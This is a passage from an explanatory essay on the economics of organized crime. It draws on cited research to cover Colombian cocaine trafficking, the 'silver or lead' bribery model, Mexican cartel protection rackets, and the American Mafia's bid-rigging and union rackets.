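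The pattern has lasted. According to Indepaz (2026), a Colombian peace institute sympathetic to the government of Gustavo Petro, 180 of the country's 1,122 municipalities had coca in 2024, and ten of those grew half the crop. About 90 percent of the crop was in places that had grown it for a decade. In the department of Cauca, UNODC found that half the municipalities with coca had seen fighting between armed groups and government forces, compared with a fifth of those without. Coca attracts armed groups, but farmers also plant it where armed groups already keep the police away, so the comparison cannot show which came first.

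### Escobar's war and Cali's bribes

Traffickers in both cities bribed officials and threatened those who refused, but Pablo Escobar of Medellín went much further. He wanted above all to avoid extradition to the United States, where he could not bribe or frighten his way out of prison. His men killed the justice minister, Rodrigo Lara Bonilla, in 1984, and the leading presidential candidate, Luis Carlos Galán, in 1989. Later that year they blew up an airliner, killing 110 people.

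The violence won concessions from the state. A new constitution banned the extradition of Colombian citizens in 1991, and Escobar surrendered on condition that he could live in a comfortable prison that his own men largely controlled. He escaped the following year when the government tried to move him. By then he had made enemies of the Colombian state, the United States and many other traffickers, and Cali's leaders helped pay for a vigilante group that killed his associates. Police shot him dead in December 1993.

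Gilberto and Miguel Rodríguez Orejuela, who led the Cali group, preferred to look like businessmen. They invested in legal companies, paid police and politicians, and gave money to Ernesto Samper's successful presidential campaign in 1994. After the payments became public, the United States put heavy pressure on Samper to prove that he did not work for the brothers. Police caught both of them in the summer of 1995.

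So the quieter approach gave Cali less than two extra years, and some of that time may have been due to Escobar keeping the police busy. Bribery spared Cali a war it could not win, but a group that handled so much of Colombia's cocaine could not stay inconspicuous for long.

### After the cartels

In 1997, Zabludoff expected that breaking up the core groups would interrupt the flow of cocaine for a few months at most. He thought the industry would split into many smaller exporters, with Mexicans and others taking a larger share. Both predictions proved largely correct. Coca farming also moved from Peru and Bolivia into Colombia in the late 1990s, so Colombia produced more coca after breaking up its best-known trafficking groups than it had before.

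Mexican groups gained the most. They already had routes for smuggling marijuana and heroin into the United States, and the Colombians had been hiring them for years. In Zabludoff's accounts, a smuggler who took a ton of cocaine across the border earned $2.5 million if he was paid in cash. If he was paid with 40 percent of the load, he got cocaine worth $5.2 million but had to find buyers for it.

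This arrangement reduced a typical Colombian group's yearly profit on American sales from $130 million to $88 million, by Zabludoff's own figures, although he thought it saved the Colombians money because the cocaine had cost them so little. It also turned their smugglers into wholesalers who could eventually do without them. By 2013, according to Chicago magazine, the Sinaloa cartel was buying cocaine in the Andes for $2,200 a kilo and selling it in Chicago for $35,000.

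Colombian cocaine output eventually grew enormously, though not steadily. *Cocaine trade overtakes oil as Colombia's largest export* (Aranguren Hernández, 2026) summarizes a study from Eafit University that puts output at less than 300 tonnes in 2013 and nearly 3,000 in 2024. The FARC signed a peace agreement in 2016 and mostly disarmed, but other armed groups took over much of its territory. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a program to eradicate coca farming failed, and that by 2022 potential output was more than three times its 2015 level.

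### Seizures in Colombia, killings in Mexico

Colombian police and soldiers could still make cocaine scarcer for a while by seizing more of it. In *Scarcity without Leviathan*, Castillo, Mejia and Restrepo studied how this affected Mexico, where several groups were fighting over the routes.

In a summary for the Cato Institute, the three researchers start from the idea that users do not cut back much when cocaine gets more expensive. If seizures reduce the amount that reaches the market by 10 percent and the price rises by 25 percent, traffickers earn 12.5 percent more in total (0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125). Rival groups then have more reason to fight over the money, since no court protects anyone's share.

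To test it, they compared seizures in Colombia with violence in Mexico month by month. Violence in Mexico rose when Colombian seizures made cocaine scarce. Police in Colombia do not usually time raids according to violence in Mexico, so the violence is unlikely to have caused the seizures. Violence rose more in municipalities near the United States, in those with several cartels, and in those where voters strongly supported the PAN, the party then in power.

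*Scarcity without Leviathan* (2020) estimates that the fall in supply from Colombia could account for 10 to 14 percent of the increase in violence in Mexico between 2006 and 2009. The estimate applies an effect measured over months to a shortage that lasted years, during which the groups could have adjusted. Even if the estimate is right, most of the increase had other causes.

Castillo and Kronick reach a similar conclusion with a model of agreements between traffickers. Higher profits make it more tempting to break a truce. Kingpin removal, the arrest or killing of leaders to weaken their groups, also makes truces less stable, because a boss who expects to be dead or in prison next year has less reason to keep a promise that benefits him only later.

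Seizures don't necessarily cause violence. If users bought much less when seizures raised the price, traffickers would earn less and have less to fight over.

### The trade in 2026

World cocaine output is at a record. The UNODC estimates that the world produced about 4,100 tonnes in 2024, with a plausible range of 3,800 to 4,700 (Palacios, 2026, *Ecuador ports and bananas fuel record global cocaine trade, UN finds*). Colombia seized 966 tonnes that year.

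Colombian cocaine output has risen over the long term, but the timing of the rise is in doubt. UNODC estimated that output jumped by 53 percent in 2023, to 2,664 tonnes. That jump accounted for nearly all of the reported growth in world output that year, from 2,757 tonnes to 3,708 tonnes, the figure in a UNODC release on ReliefWeb. According to Indepaz, UNODC has since acknowledged flaws in its method and will not publish a new output figure for Colombia until it has revised the method. Indepaz argues that the increase began years earlier. The area under coca is less disputed, at 261,000 hectares in 2024. *Conversaciones sobre incautaciones narcotrafico y otros bemoles* (Gonzalez Posso, 2026) cites official figures of 267,000 hectares for 2025.

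Falling wholesale prices in Europe suggest that cocaine exports have not fallen, contrary to the official argument, which Gonzalez Posso also relays, that seizures have grown faster than the crop. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *European Drug Trends Monitor* (2026) puts the wholesale price in Belgium and the Netherlands at €15,000 to €16,000 a kilo in 2025, down from the mid-€20,000s or more. GeoGarage gives a much higher figure for western Europe, $39,000 to $45,000, which may reflect older data. DEA analysts found that American air strikes on suspected drug boats had no effect on cocaine supply or price in the United States, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and traffickers switched to larger boats and stayed closer to the coast.

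The Eafit study estimated that cocaine brought Colombia about $16.5 billion in 2024, which was 4.4 percent of national income and more than the country earned from oil exports. For 3,000 tonnes of cocaine, that works out to $5,500 a kilo, close to the price at a Colombian harbor in 2013. Most of the markup after that goes to people outside Colombia.

Colombia's largest trafficking group today is the Clan del Golfo, or Gulf Clan. The Quincy Institute traces it to the AUC, a federation of right-wing paramilitaries that also trafficked drugs. Tens of thousands of AUC fighters disarmed in the 2000s, and the government jailed many of the group's leaders or sent them to the United States. Some of the remaining units became regional gangs, from which the Clan grew. In October 2026, *Colombia Arrests 5 Gulf Clan Suspects, 1 Wanted by US* (Martínez, 2026) reported the arrest of five suspected members.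 Four were accused of taking part in the killing of two police officers, and the fifth was wanted by a Texas court.

Press reports in 2025 commonly put the Clan's membership at about 9,000, though such totals tend to mix fighters with helpers. That is several times the combined full-time staff of Zabludoff's ten core groups. The Clan needs so many people because it holds territory, where it taxes other people's cocaine and extorts legal businesses, whereas an exporter mostly needed managers and contractors. The Clan's income is much harder to estimate. The $16.5 billion is a rough ceiling on what it could earn from cocaine inside Colombia, and it shares that money with rival groups, independent exporters and farmers.

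## Bribing, threatening and electing officials

Pablo Escobar murdered officials who got in his way, and the Cali cartel's leaders mostly bribed them, but both wanted the police and courts to leave their business alone. A criminal group captures an official or public body when it gains control of them through bribes, threats or help in elections. Nearly every large criminal group has had captured officials. It is harder to tell whether those officials made the groups large or whether only large groups could afford them.

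### What captured officials do

A captured official can warn a group about raids, let its shipments through and drop cases against its members. He can also arrest its competitors, which may be worth even more because their customers then need a new supplier. *Drugs, Violence, and State-Sponsored Protection Rackets in Mexico and Colombia* (Snyder and Durán Martínez, 2009) uses the term "state-sponsored protection racket" for arrangements in which officials enforce the law selectively in return for a share of a group's profits.

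Recent accusations against Mexican officials suggest what such services cost. In April 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged Rubén Rocha Moya, the governor of Sinaloa, and nine other current and former officials with helping the Sinaloa cartel. *Governor Of Sinaloa And Nine Other Current And Former Mexican Officials Charged* alleges that the Chapitos, a faction run by sons of the imprisoned trafficker Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, paid the state's deputy attorney general about $11,000 a month to protect its members from arrest and tell them about planned US-backed operations. A police commander in Culiacán, the state capital, allegedly got a little over $1,600 a month and let the faction use his officers to arrest, kidnap and murder people. Other police forces allegedly guarded drug loads.

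No court has tested these claims. If the figures are right, protection was cheap. The deputy attorney general's $132,000 a year was less than the American wholesale price of five kilos of cocaine, and the police commander's pay was less than the price of one.

### Silver or lead

Officials may accept such small bribes partly because refusing is dangerous. Colombian traffickers used to ask judges and other officials "*plata o plomo?*" ("silver or lead?"), meaning a bribe or a bullet. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models this choice mathematically.

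An official who does the group a favor receives a bribe, *b*, and bears a cost, *c*. The cost covers his conscience, the trouble of keeping the deal secret and the risk of getting caught. An official who refuses suffers a punishment, *p*. He keeps his salary, *w*, either way, so he accepts if

w + b − c ≥ w − p, which simplifies to b ≥ c − p

Every dollar's worth of harm that the group can credibly threaten therefore takes a dollar off the bribe.

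For example, suppose a favor is worth $40,000 to a gang, and doing it would cost the official the equivalent of $50,000. If the gang can only offer money, it has to pay at least $50,000, which is more than the favor is worth. But if it can also threaten him with a beating that he would pay $30,000 to avoid, a bribe of $20,000 is enough.

Some officials will refuse anyway, perhaps because they are honest or because somebody is watching them. The gang then has to carry out the threat, or nobody will believe the next one. If one official in ten refuses, and each beating costs the gang $60,000 in wages and police attention, its average profit per official is

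0.9 × ($40,000 − $20,000) − 0.1 × $60,000 = $12,000

| | Bribe only | Bribe and threat |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe the official will accept | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Smallest favor worth buying | $50,000 | About $26,700 |
| Effect on an official who accepts | None | $30,000 worse off |
| Effect on an official who refuses | None | $30,000 worse off |

Threats make bribery cheaper, so many smaller favors become worth buying and corruption becomes more common. They also make public office a worse job, even for officials who take the money. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that violent countries will tend to have more corruption and less able politicians, because people with good alternatives stay out of politics.

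Taken literally, the formula implies that a believable death threat should make bribes unnecessary. In the model, groups always use both, because punishments take more and more resources to inflict as they become more severe. A simpler reason may be that a frightened official does only what he has to, and a monthly payment also gives him a reason to volunteer information and something to hide.

Colombia shows how little effort it can take to intimidate officials. In June 2002, the FARC guerrillas demanded the resignation of 463 of the country's 1,098 mayors. Two months later, two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned. By one count, 1,600 of Colombia's 4,500 judges had received death threats. When court employees went on strike in 1989, they asked for bulletproof vests and armored cars instead of higher pay.

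Raising officials' pay is a common remedy for corruption, but in the basic model it doesn't affect whether an official accepts a bribe, because he keeps his salary either way. Pulejo and Querubín (2023), in *Plata y Plomo*, found that better-paid politicians were more likely to prevent corruption in public contracts and also suffered more criminal violence. The model can explain both results if it is extended so that an official who gets caught loses his job. A higher salary then gives him more to lose from corruption, so the group both offers more money and threatens more harm.

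The study gives less support to the prediction that able people avoid politics. Higher pay changed how politicians behaved in office, but Pulejo and Querubín did not find that it worked by attracting better politicians.

### One police force or several

A bribe is worth more if the official who takes it controls all the enforcement. Reuter explains in his essay for the National Institute of Justice that a police force with sole authority over an illegal trade can, in effect, sell a monopoly by arresting everyone except one favored operator and taking a share of his extra profit. The economist Thomas Schelling found something like this in Miami, where criminals used the police to license bookmakers and collect money from them.

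In 1950, only the city police enforced the gambling laws in New York. By 1970, the FBI, the federal tax authorities and a state commission could also investigate gambling, so bribing one of these four agencies gave no protection from the other three.

Suppose four agencies each have an independent 20 percent chance of catching a bookmaker in a given year. If he bribes nobody, his chance of staying free is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41 percent. Bribing one agency raises it only to 51 percent. He has to bribe all four to be safe, and any of them might be honest.

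Selling a monopoly is also riskier for the police when other agencies are around. The bookmakers they shut out have a strong reason to inform on them, and the one they favor becomes a conspicuous target. If an honest agency catches him, he can trade what he knows about the corrupt police for a lighter sentence. Reuter points out that corrupt police might therefore concentrate their real enforcement on the biggest operators, whom honest investigators are most likely to catch, and that corruption would then keep illegal businesses small.

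Individual officers can still take bribes fairly safely. An officer may charge less the second time, because the first payment caused no trouble, which suggests the bookmaker is not an informant. So a city can have a lot of petty corruption without any large criminal group.

### How corruption moved up in Chicago

Prohibition changed which officials were worth bribing. Jared Joseph and Chris Smith used the Capone Database to compare corrupt officials before and after 1920, as summarized in the American Society of Criminology's *Corruption in Chicago Before, During Prohibition Varied Based on Time, Position, Context*. Police fell from 14 percent of the organized crime network to 2.6 percent, and those who remained were less central. Politicians stayed at 5 percent and remained deeply involved.

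Joseph and Smith conclude that as crime became more profitable, corruption moved up the political ladder to fewer people who were more deeply involved. "Fewer" is true of their share of the network, but the network itself had grown. The percentages work out as follows:

| | Before Prohibition | During Prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| People in the network | 267 | 937 |
| Police | About 37 | About 24 |
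| Politicians | About 13 | About 47 |

So there were more corrupt politicians than before, and somewhat fewer corrupt police.

The shift from bribing policemen to bribing politicians makes sense given what the criminals were selling. The owner of a single brothel mainly needed the local policemen to ignore it, but a gang that delivered beer across several districts needed someone who could give orders to all the policemen along the route. The records may exaggerate the shift, though, because reporters and investigators in the 1920s probably cared more about a bribed alderman than a bribed patrolman.

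### Protection under one-party rule in Mexico

Mexico had something close to a single seller of protection for much of the twentieth century. The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) held national power from 1929 to 2000 and every state governorship until 1989. Governors, prosecutors and police chiefs all depended on the party for their careers, so if the right official made a deal, the others were likely to honor it.

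Traffickers had to pay the officials, report people who trafficked without permission, and occasionally supply an arrest that Mexico could show to the United States. The police got praise and promotions, and the party got campaign funds. By the early 1990s four large organizations, based in Tijuana, Juárez, Sinaloa and the Gulf region, dominated the trade, with relatively little violence.

Snyder and Durán Martínez argue that such an arrangement needs a fairly strong state. Traffickers have no reason to pay police who cannot do them much harm. Officials also need to stay in their posts long enough to keep their promises, and traffickers need enough control over their men to prevent killings that would embarrass their protectors. Mexican traffickers got their protection from a state that could have hurt them, whereas the Sicilian Mafia found customers because the state was weak.

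The number of officials selling protection, and of groups buying it, also affects how much violence to expect.

| Officials selling protection | Criminal groups | Expected violence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | Low | Neither side has a competitor |
| One | Several | Moderate | Groups compete for the official's favor |
| Several | One | Moderate | Officials compete for the group's money |
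| Several | Several | High | Both sides compete, and deals are unreliable |

On this account, criminals like having several officials to choose from, because competition lowers the price of protection. Reuter thought that overlapping agencies made protection worse and more expensive. Both can be right in different places. A group can pay only the cheapest of several police chiefs if any one of them can keep it safe, but it has to pay them all if each can arrest its members.

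### How the protection broke down

The arrangement began to fail when the PRI started losing elections. In 1989, the conservative National Action Party (PAN) won the governorship of Baja California, where the Tijuana organization was based. Opposition parties won more states in the 1990s, and the PAN won the presidency in 2000.

Guillermo Trejo and Sandra Ley studied the consequences in *Why Did Drug Cartels Go to War in Mexico?* (2018). They collected records of murders between cartels from 1995 to 2006, before the federal government's large campaign against the cartels. These murders were strongly associated with the spread of opposition victories in governors' elections.

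Their interviews with opposition governors suggest why. A new governor usually replaced senior officials in the state prosecutor's office and the judicial police, where traffickers had their protectors. This cancelled the protection deals even if the governor had no plan to fight the cartels, and nobody knew who would get the new ones.

Cartels that had lost their protectors had to worry about rivals and the new police. Trejo and Ley argue that cartels created private militias to defend themselves and later used them to invade each other's territory. The Tijuana organization recruited members of San Diego street gangs. The Gulf cartel hired deserters from the Mexican army's special forces, who became known as Los Zetas. Los Zetas broke away in 2010 and fought the Gulf cartel, according to the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Mexico*.

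The Gulf cartel fits the argument less well, because the PRI kept governing the cartel's home state of Tamaulipas. The cartel may have armed itself because it expected to lose its protection later, or because its rivals were arming. Once one cartel had a militia, the others needed one regardless of who won their state elections.

States that voted out the PRI may also have differed from the rest in ways that made violence more likely. Melissa Dell's *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (2015) avoids much of this problem by comparing towns where the PAN's candidate for mayor barely won with towns where the candidate barely lost. Such narrow results are largely a matter of luck, so the two groups of towns should have been similar in other respects.

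Dell studied the years after the PAN president Felipe Calderón sent the army against the cartels in late 2006. Drug-related killings rose substantially in towns that the PAN had narrowly won. Most of the evidence suggested that the violence came from rival traffickers trying to take over territory where a crackdown had weakened the group in control. PAN victories also pushed drug traffic onto other routes, and violence rose there too.

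Dell's comparison is better evidence of cause and effect than the link between governors and murders, but it measures something slightly different because PAN mayors were taking part in a crackdown, while many of the earlier governors had only replaced staff. Both studies suggest that a group's hold on its territory depended on what local officials did. The two periods were also connected, since most of the killing after 2007 happened in places where cartels had already fought in the 1990s and early 2000s.

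These wars changed what kind of group could survive. Traffickers with good official protection needed pilots, drivers and contacts in the prosecutor's office, but comparatively few gunmen. Without that protection, they needed a large armed force. Losing the officials they controlled therefore probably made some cartels larger, at least by number of members.

The gunmen also helped cartels gain control of new officials. A mayor or a town police chief is much easier to frighten than a national ministry. Cartels have mostly used violence to influence how individual officials apply the law, whereas Escobar's bombs were meant to change the law itself. The Canadian board cites the researcher Vanda Felbab-Brown, who told the US Senate in 2025 that Mexican cartels had gained control of more political offices and unprecedented influence over elections.

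### Delivering votes

For a criminal group, helping a politician win office can be better than bribing him afterwards, because he may need the same help at the next election. The group can also sell election help that a legal business usually cannot offer.

*Mafia in the Ballot Box* (De Feo and De Luca, 2017) models this trade as a mafia selling a block of votes to a party, at a price that depends on how close the election is. A party that expects to win by 20,000 votes has little use for a mafia's 5,000, but a party in a race that could go either way by 2,000 might pay a great deal for them. The difference was smaller in practice because Italy's proportional system gave every vote some value.

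De Feo and De Luca studied Sicilian results in parliamentary elections from 1946 to 1992. They found that the Mafia gave the Christian Democrats significant support from at least the 1970s, when the Communists had become a serious threat to the party. They also found evidence that the Mafia got advantages in the construction industry in return. The timing is the most persuasive part, because if Mafia towns had simply been more conservative, the Christian Democrats should have had a similar advantage there in the 1950s.

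In Colombia, the AUC paramilitaries influenced elections for both Congress and the presidency. Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Rafael Santos argue in *The Monopoly of Violence* (2013) that this gave some politicians a reason to leave the paramilitaries alone. A president who sends the army into a region to remove an armed group may lose the votes that the group delivers there.

In data from 1991 to 2006, paramilitaries tended to persist where they had delivered votes to a president whose views were close to their own. The pattern was stronger in areas where he would otherwise have done badly, and where the extra votes therefore helped him most. The theory predicts this, but the evidence is a correlation, and the most heavily armed groups could have been both the best at delivering votes and the hardest to remove. Delivering votes also did not protect the paramilitaries permanently, because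 the government later jailed or extradited many AUC leaders.

### The Sinaloa case

The charges against Rocha Moya describe a similar bargain. The prosecutors allege that the Chapitos kidnapped and intimidated his rivals before he became governor in November 2021, and that he promised to protect their drug business in return. He denies wrongdoing and calls the charges politically motivated.

He took leave in early May 2026. Two of the other accused, Sinaloa's former security and finance ministers, surrendered to American authorities that month. A New York judge has called the evidence against the former security minister "abundant", according to Mexico News Daily's *NY judge sees ‘abundant’ evidence against Sinaloa’s former top security official*.

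The US has indicted the governor, but in July Mexico's attorney general's office said there was not enough evidence to arrest and extradite him, as Mendoza (2026) reported in *La FGR lanza nuevo señalamiento contra Estados Unidos por el caso Rocha*. In August he said that the office had found nothing against him and that he was returning from leave. His party objected so strongly that he asked for leave again the next day, according to ABC News' *Mexican governor indicted by the US seeks leave again* (2026).

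President Claudia Sheinbaum said on September 2 that Mexico could not detain Governor Rocha Moya because the United States had not sent the further evidence Mexico had requested. She said the American position was that an urgent arrest request does not require any (Aristegui Noticias, *Sheinbaum sobre Rocha Moya*). She also argued that Mexican law gives less weight to testimony than American law does. Her legal adviser added that when Mexico makes similar requests, the United States asks for more evidence or a formal extradition request. On December 5 the governor was still on leave, and a former head of the DEA was publicly urging Mexico to arrest him (Hernández, 2026, *Ex director de la DEA pide a México detener a Rocha Moya*).

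Sheinbaum's government has arrested 60 less senior officials, including mayors and municipal security chiefs, in an operation called Enjambre, according to *Sinaloa Governor Indicted*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The paper also argues that she has largely shielded more senior politicians. If that is right, the campaign has mostly removed the officials a cartel can most easily replace. But cases against mayors may also be easier to prove.

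Part of the dispute is about whether a Mexican governor loses his constitutional immunity from prosecution when he takes leave, and legal scholars disagree. Dal Bó and colleagues argue that immunity can reduce corruption where courts are weak, because it stops criminals from threatening honest officials with false charges. But it also makes guilty officials harder to prosecute.

### Whether capture or size comes first

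A group usually needs some size before it can capture important officials. It has to be rich enough to pay them every month, make threats they believe, and have the discipline not to embarrass them. A crew of five can bribe a patrolman but has little to offer a governor. The Colombian exporters made fortunes from cocaine before they could bargain with national politicians.

Criminal groups can also gain control of officials before they grow large, and this can determine which groups grow. Johnny Torrio's large breweries, for example, depended on bribes. When Mexican police acted on traffickers' reports about unlicensed competitors, they helped determine which traffickers stayed in business.

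A group's size and its official protection probably build on each other. A small group can bribe a local policeman, grow under his protection, and then afford to bribe his boss. If Reuter is right, this process is likely to stall where several independent agencies can arrest the same people. The group would have to corrupt all of them at once, and it may never earn enough under partial protection to do so.

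Mexico is the closest thing to a test of what happens when a group loses its protectors after growing large. The cartels did not break up into small crews. By then they had the money to hire gunmen, who helped them bring new officials under their control. They rarely went without protection for long, so it is hard to say how large they could have stayed without it.

Even very large groups were vulnerable to officials they could not influence, such as the federal tax investigators who pursued Capone and the American judges Escobar feared.

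## Serving legal businesses and unions: the American Mafia

The United States had working courts and federal police whom the Mafia could rarely bribe. Even so, with only about 5,000 members nationwide, the Mafia gained influence over construction, garbage collection, garment trucking and the docks in and around New York. Most people in these industries were ordinary businessmen and workers. The Mafia served the businessmen mainly by enforcing their agreements not to compete, which American courts will not enforce because they are illegal.

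### Families and the Commission

The American families were independent but worked in much the same way, according to *Beyond Goodfellas and The Godfather* (2020), a summary of work by the legal scholar James B. Jacobs. Each had a boss, an underboss (his deputy) and a consigliere (his adviser). Below them, captains led crews of initiated members, or soldiers, who had associates of their own.

Soldiers had to find their own income and pass a share of it up to their superiors. *Busting the Mob* (Jacobs, Panarella and Worthington, 1994) reprints evidence about this from Joseph Pistone, an FBI agent who spent six years undercover around the Bonanno family. The captain of his crew praised him for making money instead of always asking for it like other members.

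The New York bosses and some others set up a Commission in 1931 to settle disputes between families. It also approved new members. Angelo Lonardo, a former underboss in Cleveland, testified that he was proposed for membership in the late 1930s but had to wait until the late 1940s because the Commission had stopped all admissions. The New York families had been taking in too many men, some of whom had paid to get in. Georgia's thieves-in-law later failed to stop people from buying membership in the same way.

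Jacobs and colleagues found too little evidence to conclude that the Commission could settle disputes among all the country's families, let alone direct their crimes, though prosecutors sometimes described it as a national board of directors. They also warned that most of what is known comes from trials, where prosecutors wanted the Mafia to look powerful and efficient.

### Why competing firms hire an enforcer

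Firms that compete on price can all earn more if they agree to divide up their customers and raise prices. But each firm can then earn even more by secretly undercutting the others, who can't sue because the agreement is illegal. Three firms may be able to watch each other, but an agreement among three hundred will probably collapse unless somebody punishes cheats. A mafioso with a reputation for violence can do that for a fee.

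Gambetta and Reuter (1996), in *Conspiracy among the many*, found this arrangement in most of the Sicilian and American industries they had studied. They argue that the firms the Mafia seems to coerce often benefit most.

Racketeering of this kind works only in certain trades. *Regulating Rackets* (Reuter, 1984) describes these as trades with simple technology, little advantage for large firms, nearly identical products, local markets and owners of low social standing. Such trades tend to have many small firms that can compete only on price. A shared ethnic background between the owners and the racketeers also helps.

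Deadlines make customers and firms easier to threaten. Garbage has to be collected before it rots, and concrete has to be poured before it hardens. Manhattan builders had almost nowhere to store materials, so each delivery had to arrive on schedule. Union foremen checked drivers' membership at the gates of building sites and could hold up a delivery. A racketeer who controlled the union could therefore ruin a firm without physically hurting anyone.

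### The concrete club

In the early 1980s, James Costigan was a partner in X.L.O. Concrete in New York. Ralph Scopo, a Colombo family soldier and president of the concrete workers' district council, kept inviting him to join what its members called the Club.

Scopo explained the rules, which Costigan later described in court. Representatives of four Mafia families decided which member firm would get each large job in Manhattan. The chosen firm worked out its costs, then added 15 percent for itself and 2 percent for the families. An executive at a concrete supplier told the other members what to bid so that they would lose. A firm that took another member's job had to pay a penalty.

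The size of the contract determined who could have it.

| Contract | Who could take it | What the Mafia received |
|---|---|---|
| Under $2 million | Small contractors outside the Club | 1 percent, for the Colombo family |
| $2 million to $5 million | Members of the Club | 2 percent, shared by four families |
| Over $5 million | S&A Concrete only | Profits, because mobsters partly owned the firm |

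Fortune's *The Mafia's Bite of the Big Apple* (1988) puts the upper limit at $15 million instead of $5 million.

Costigan refused at first because, he said, "I didn't want to be controlled." In the spring of 1981, Scopo told him he could no longer hold the families back. Costigan took this to mean there would be strikes. A one-day stoppage on one job would cost his firm $5,000 to $10,000, because it would still have to pay about 20 people and rent a crane.

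Suppose a job cost $3 million. Under the Club's rules, the price would be about $3.52 million, including $450,000 for the contractor and about $70,000 for the families. The families' fee equaled the cost of 7 to 14 days of stoppage, so it was cheaper to pay than to fight. Costigan joined the Club and stayed until September 1984, when two FBI agents came to his office with a carton of tapes and played them for six to eight hours.

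Outsiders got less explanation. Louis Corbetta, a Connecticut contractor, spent three months preparing a $29 million bid for the concrete work on Manhattan's Javits Convention Center. The day before the deadline, an executive at his prospective concrete supplier asked him to bid high on purpose. Corbetta refused, but he dropped out after the man called the next morning and mentioned "muscle behind the whole deal". S&A won with a bid of just over $30 million, and the only other bid was $41 million. A jury convicted S&A's owners of rigging this and other contracts, but Jacobs and colleagues report that an appeals court reversed the convictions involving the top tier of jobs.

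It is hard to say how much all this raised prices. One contractor, testifying from behind a screen, told a presidential commission that the Mafia might have inflated Manhattan construction costs by as much as 20 percent. The known cases suggest a smaller increase. S&A's bid was only about 4 percent above Corbetta's, and the *New York Times* reported that a corrupt union leader had added $10 million to the cost of a $250 million apartment complex, which is also 4 percent. But Corbetta's bid may have been inflated too, because his intended supplier was part of the cartel, and *Fortune* reports that the Genovese boss, Anthony Salerno, took at least $2 on nearly every cubic yard of concrete sold in Manhattan.

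### Buying and selling garbage customers

The effect on prices is clearer in garbage collection, which New Yorkers call carting. In the early 1980s about 300 private firms served the city's shops, offices and restaurants. The largest had fewer than 20 trucks. Each carter "owned" its customers and the others didn't try to win them, although so many small firms should have competed fiercely.

When two carters claimed the same customer, they went to the grievance committee of their trade association, where a mafioso sat with the carters' leaders. The committee usually ruled for whoever had served the address first. If the customer could not be returned, the loser had to give the winner another customer of similar value, or cash. After two carters forged ledger pages and scuffed them to look old, the committee began to demand outside documents such as bills. One informant told Reuter that in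 two decades he had never heard of anyone disobeying a ruling.

These rights were secure enough to sell. When the city revoked New York Carting's license, the firm sold its business for more than $10 million, although its trucks and other equipment were worth less than $1 million. Most of its customers were sold for about 40 times their monthly bill. At the profit rate the city allowed, a carter who paid $4,000 for a customer billed at $100 a month would have needed 30 years to earn back the purchase price.

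Reuter used these prices to estimate the overcharge. He assumed that customers in a competitive market would sell for at most 10 months' billings, so the ring accounted for the other 30. The whole industry billed about $10 million a month, and he assumed that carters expected a 12 percent yearly return on what they paid:

overcharge = 30 × $10 million × 12% = $36 million a year

That overcharge was 30 percent of the industry's billings, so customers were paying about 43 percent more than they needed to. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed return. If carters wanted a 20 percent return because they feared the ring might break up, the overcharge would be $60 million.

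The city had set maximum prices since 1956, but carters got around them by exaggerating how much they collected. New York Carting charged one hotel for 213 cubic yards a month. The hotel's owner, a former civil engineer, estimated that it produced 48.

### Partners or victims

Prosecutors charged the Mafia with extorting money from the concrete contractors. The defense replied that the contractors were willing members of a profitable cartel and should have been charged too. New York State's Organized Crime Task Force largely agreed with the defense on this point.

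One way to test who controlled a racket among Chicago pasta makers during the Depression is to compare what the firms paid with what an all-powerful racketeer would have charged. Alexander (1997), in *The Rational Racketeer*, calculated that such a racketeer would have taken far more than the firms paid and charged the highest rates to the efficient firms with large presses. The actual payments included a fee on each macaroni press, which weighed most heavily on small presses.

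Alexander concluded that the racketeer was a "cartel ringmaster", whose main job was to stop members from producing too much. The fee on presses would also have helped the firms by discouraging laid-off workers from buying small disused presses and starting their own firms. This is good evidence that the firms kept much of the gain, although a racketeer who did not know how much they earned might also have charged too little.

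The concrete club looks similar. The families took 2 percent and the contractors took 15, some of which would have been ordinary profit. Costigan joined under threat and then profited. Members of a price-fixing ring can end up richer because their customers pay, unlike the landowners in Bandiera's model of Sicily, who hired guards and all ended up poorer. That helps explain why so few New York builders complained. Mario Cuomo, the governor, thought they feared delay more than violence and could easily add the cost to the price of the job.

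### Union locals and pension funds

A union branch, or local, can lawfully stop work. Its officials also negotiate wages, help decide who gets hired and choose people to manage the members' pension and health funds. A Mafia family that controlled a few officials controlled all of these powers, even though nearly all the members were honest workers.

The carpenters' council in New York had 30,000 members, and its president, Theodore Maritas, took orders from the Genovese family. Vincent DiNapoli, a Genovese racketeer, used the union to make contractors who built interior walls pay him $1,000 a week to avoid slowdowns. If they paid him more, they could hire non-union workers, so he was selling the protections the carpenters had joined the union to get. He also rigged bids for up to 2 percent of a project's value. Maritas disappeared after he refused an order to plead guilty to racketeering,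 and investigators believe he was murdered.

The Mafia gained influence over the International Brotherhood of Teamsters, the truck drivers' union and the biggest union in the country. Mafia bosses supported its national leaders in return for favors. Four families used one of its pension funds to gain interests in Las Vegas casinos, then skimmed the profits.

Legal institutions gave the Mafia several things that Reuter thought illegal businesses lacked. A pension fund could supply capital that no bank would lend to a bookmaker. A union had a steady income from dues, could make contracts that courts would enforce, and did not close when its president went to prison. Through unions, the Mafia could withhold the labor of thousands of workers without having to recruit, pay or supervise them.

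### The federal campaign

Before the 1970s, the FBI under J. Edgar Hoover largely ignored the Mafia. In 1968 Congress authorized wiretaps approved by a judge, and in 1970 it passed the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, or RICO. The act made it a crime to run an "enterprise" through a pattern of racketeering, which meant at least two serious crimes within ten years. A Mafia family counted as an enterprise, so prosecutors could try its leaders and soldiers together for different crimes and tell the jury how the whole organization worked.

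Each RICO count carried up to 20 years in prison. Congress had also created a program to protect witnesses, so a member who faced a long sentence could testify and survive. Salvatore Gravano, the Gambino underboss, admitted carrying out 19 murders and became a witness against his boss, John Gotti.

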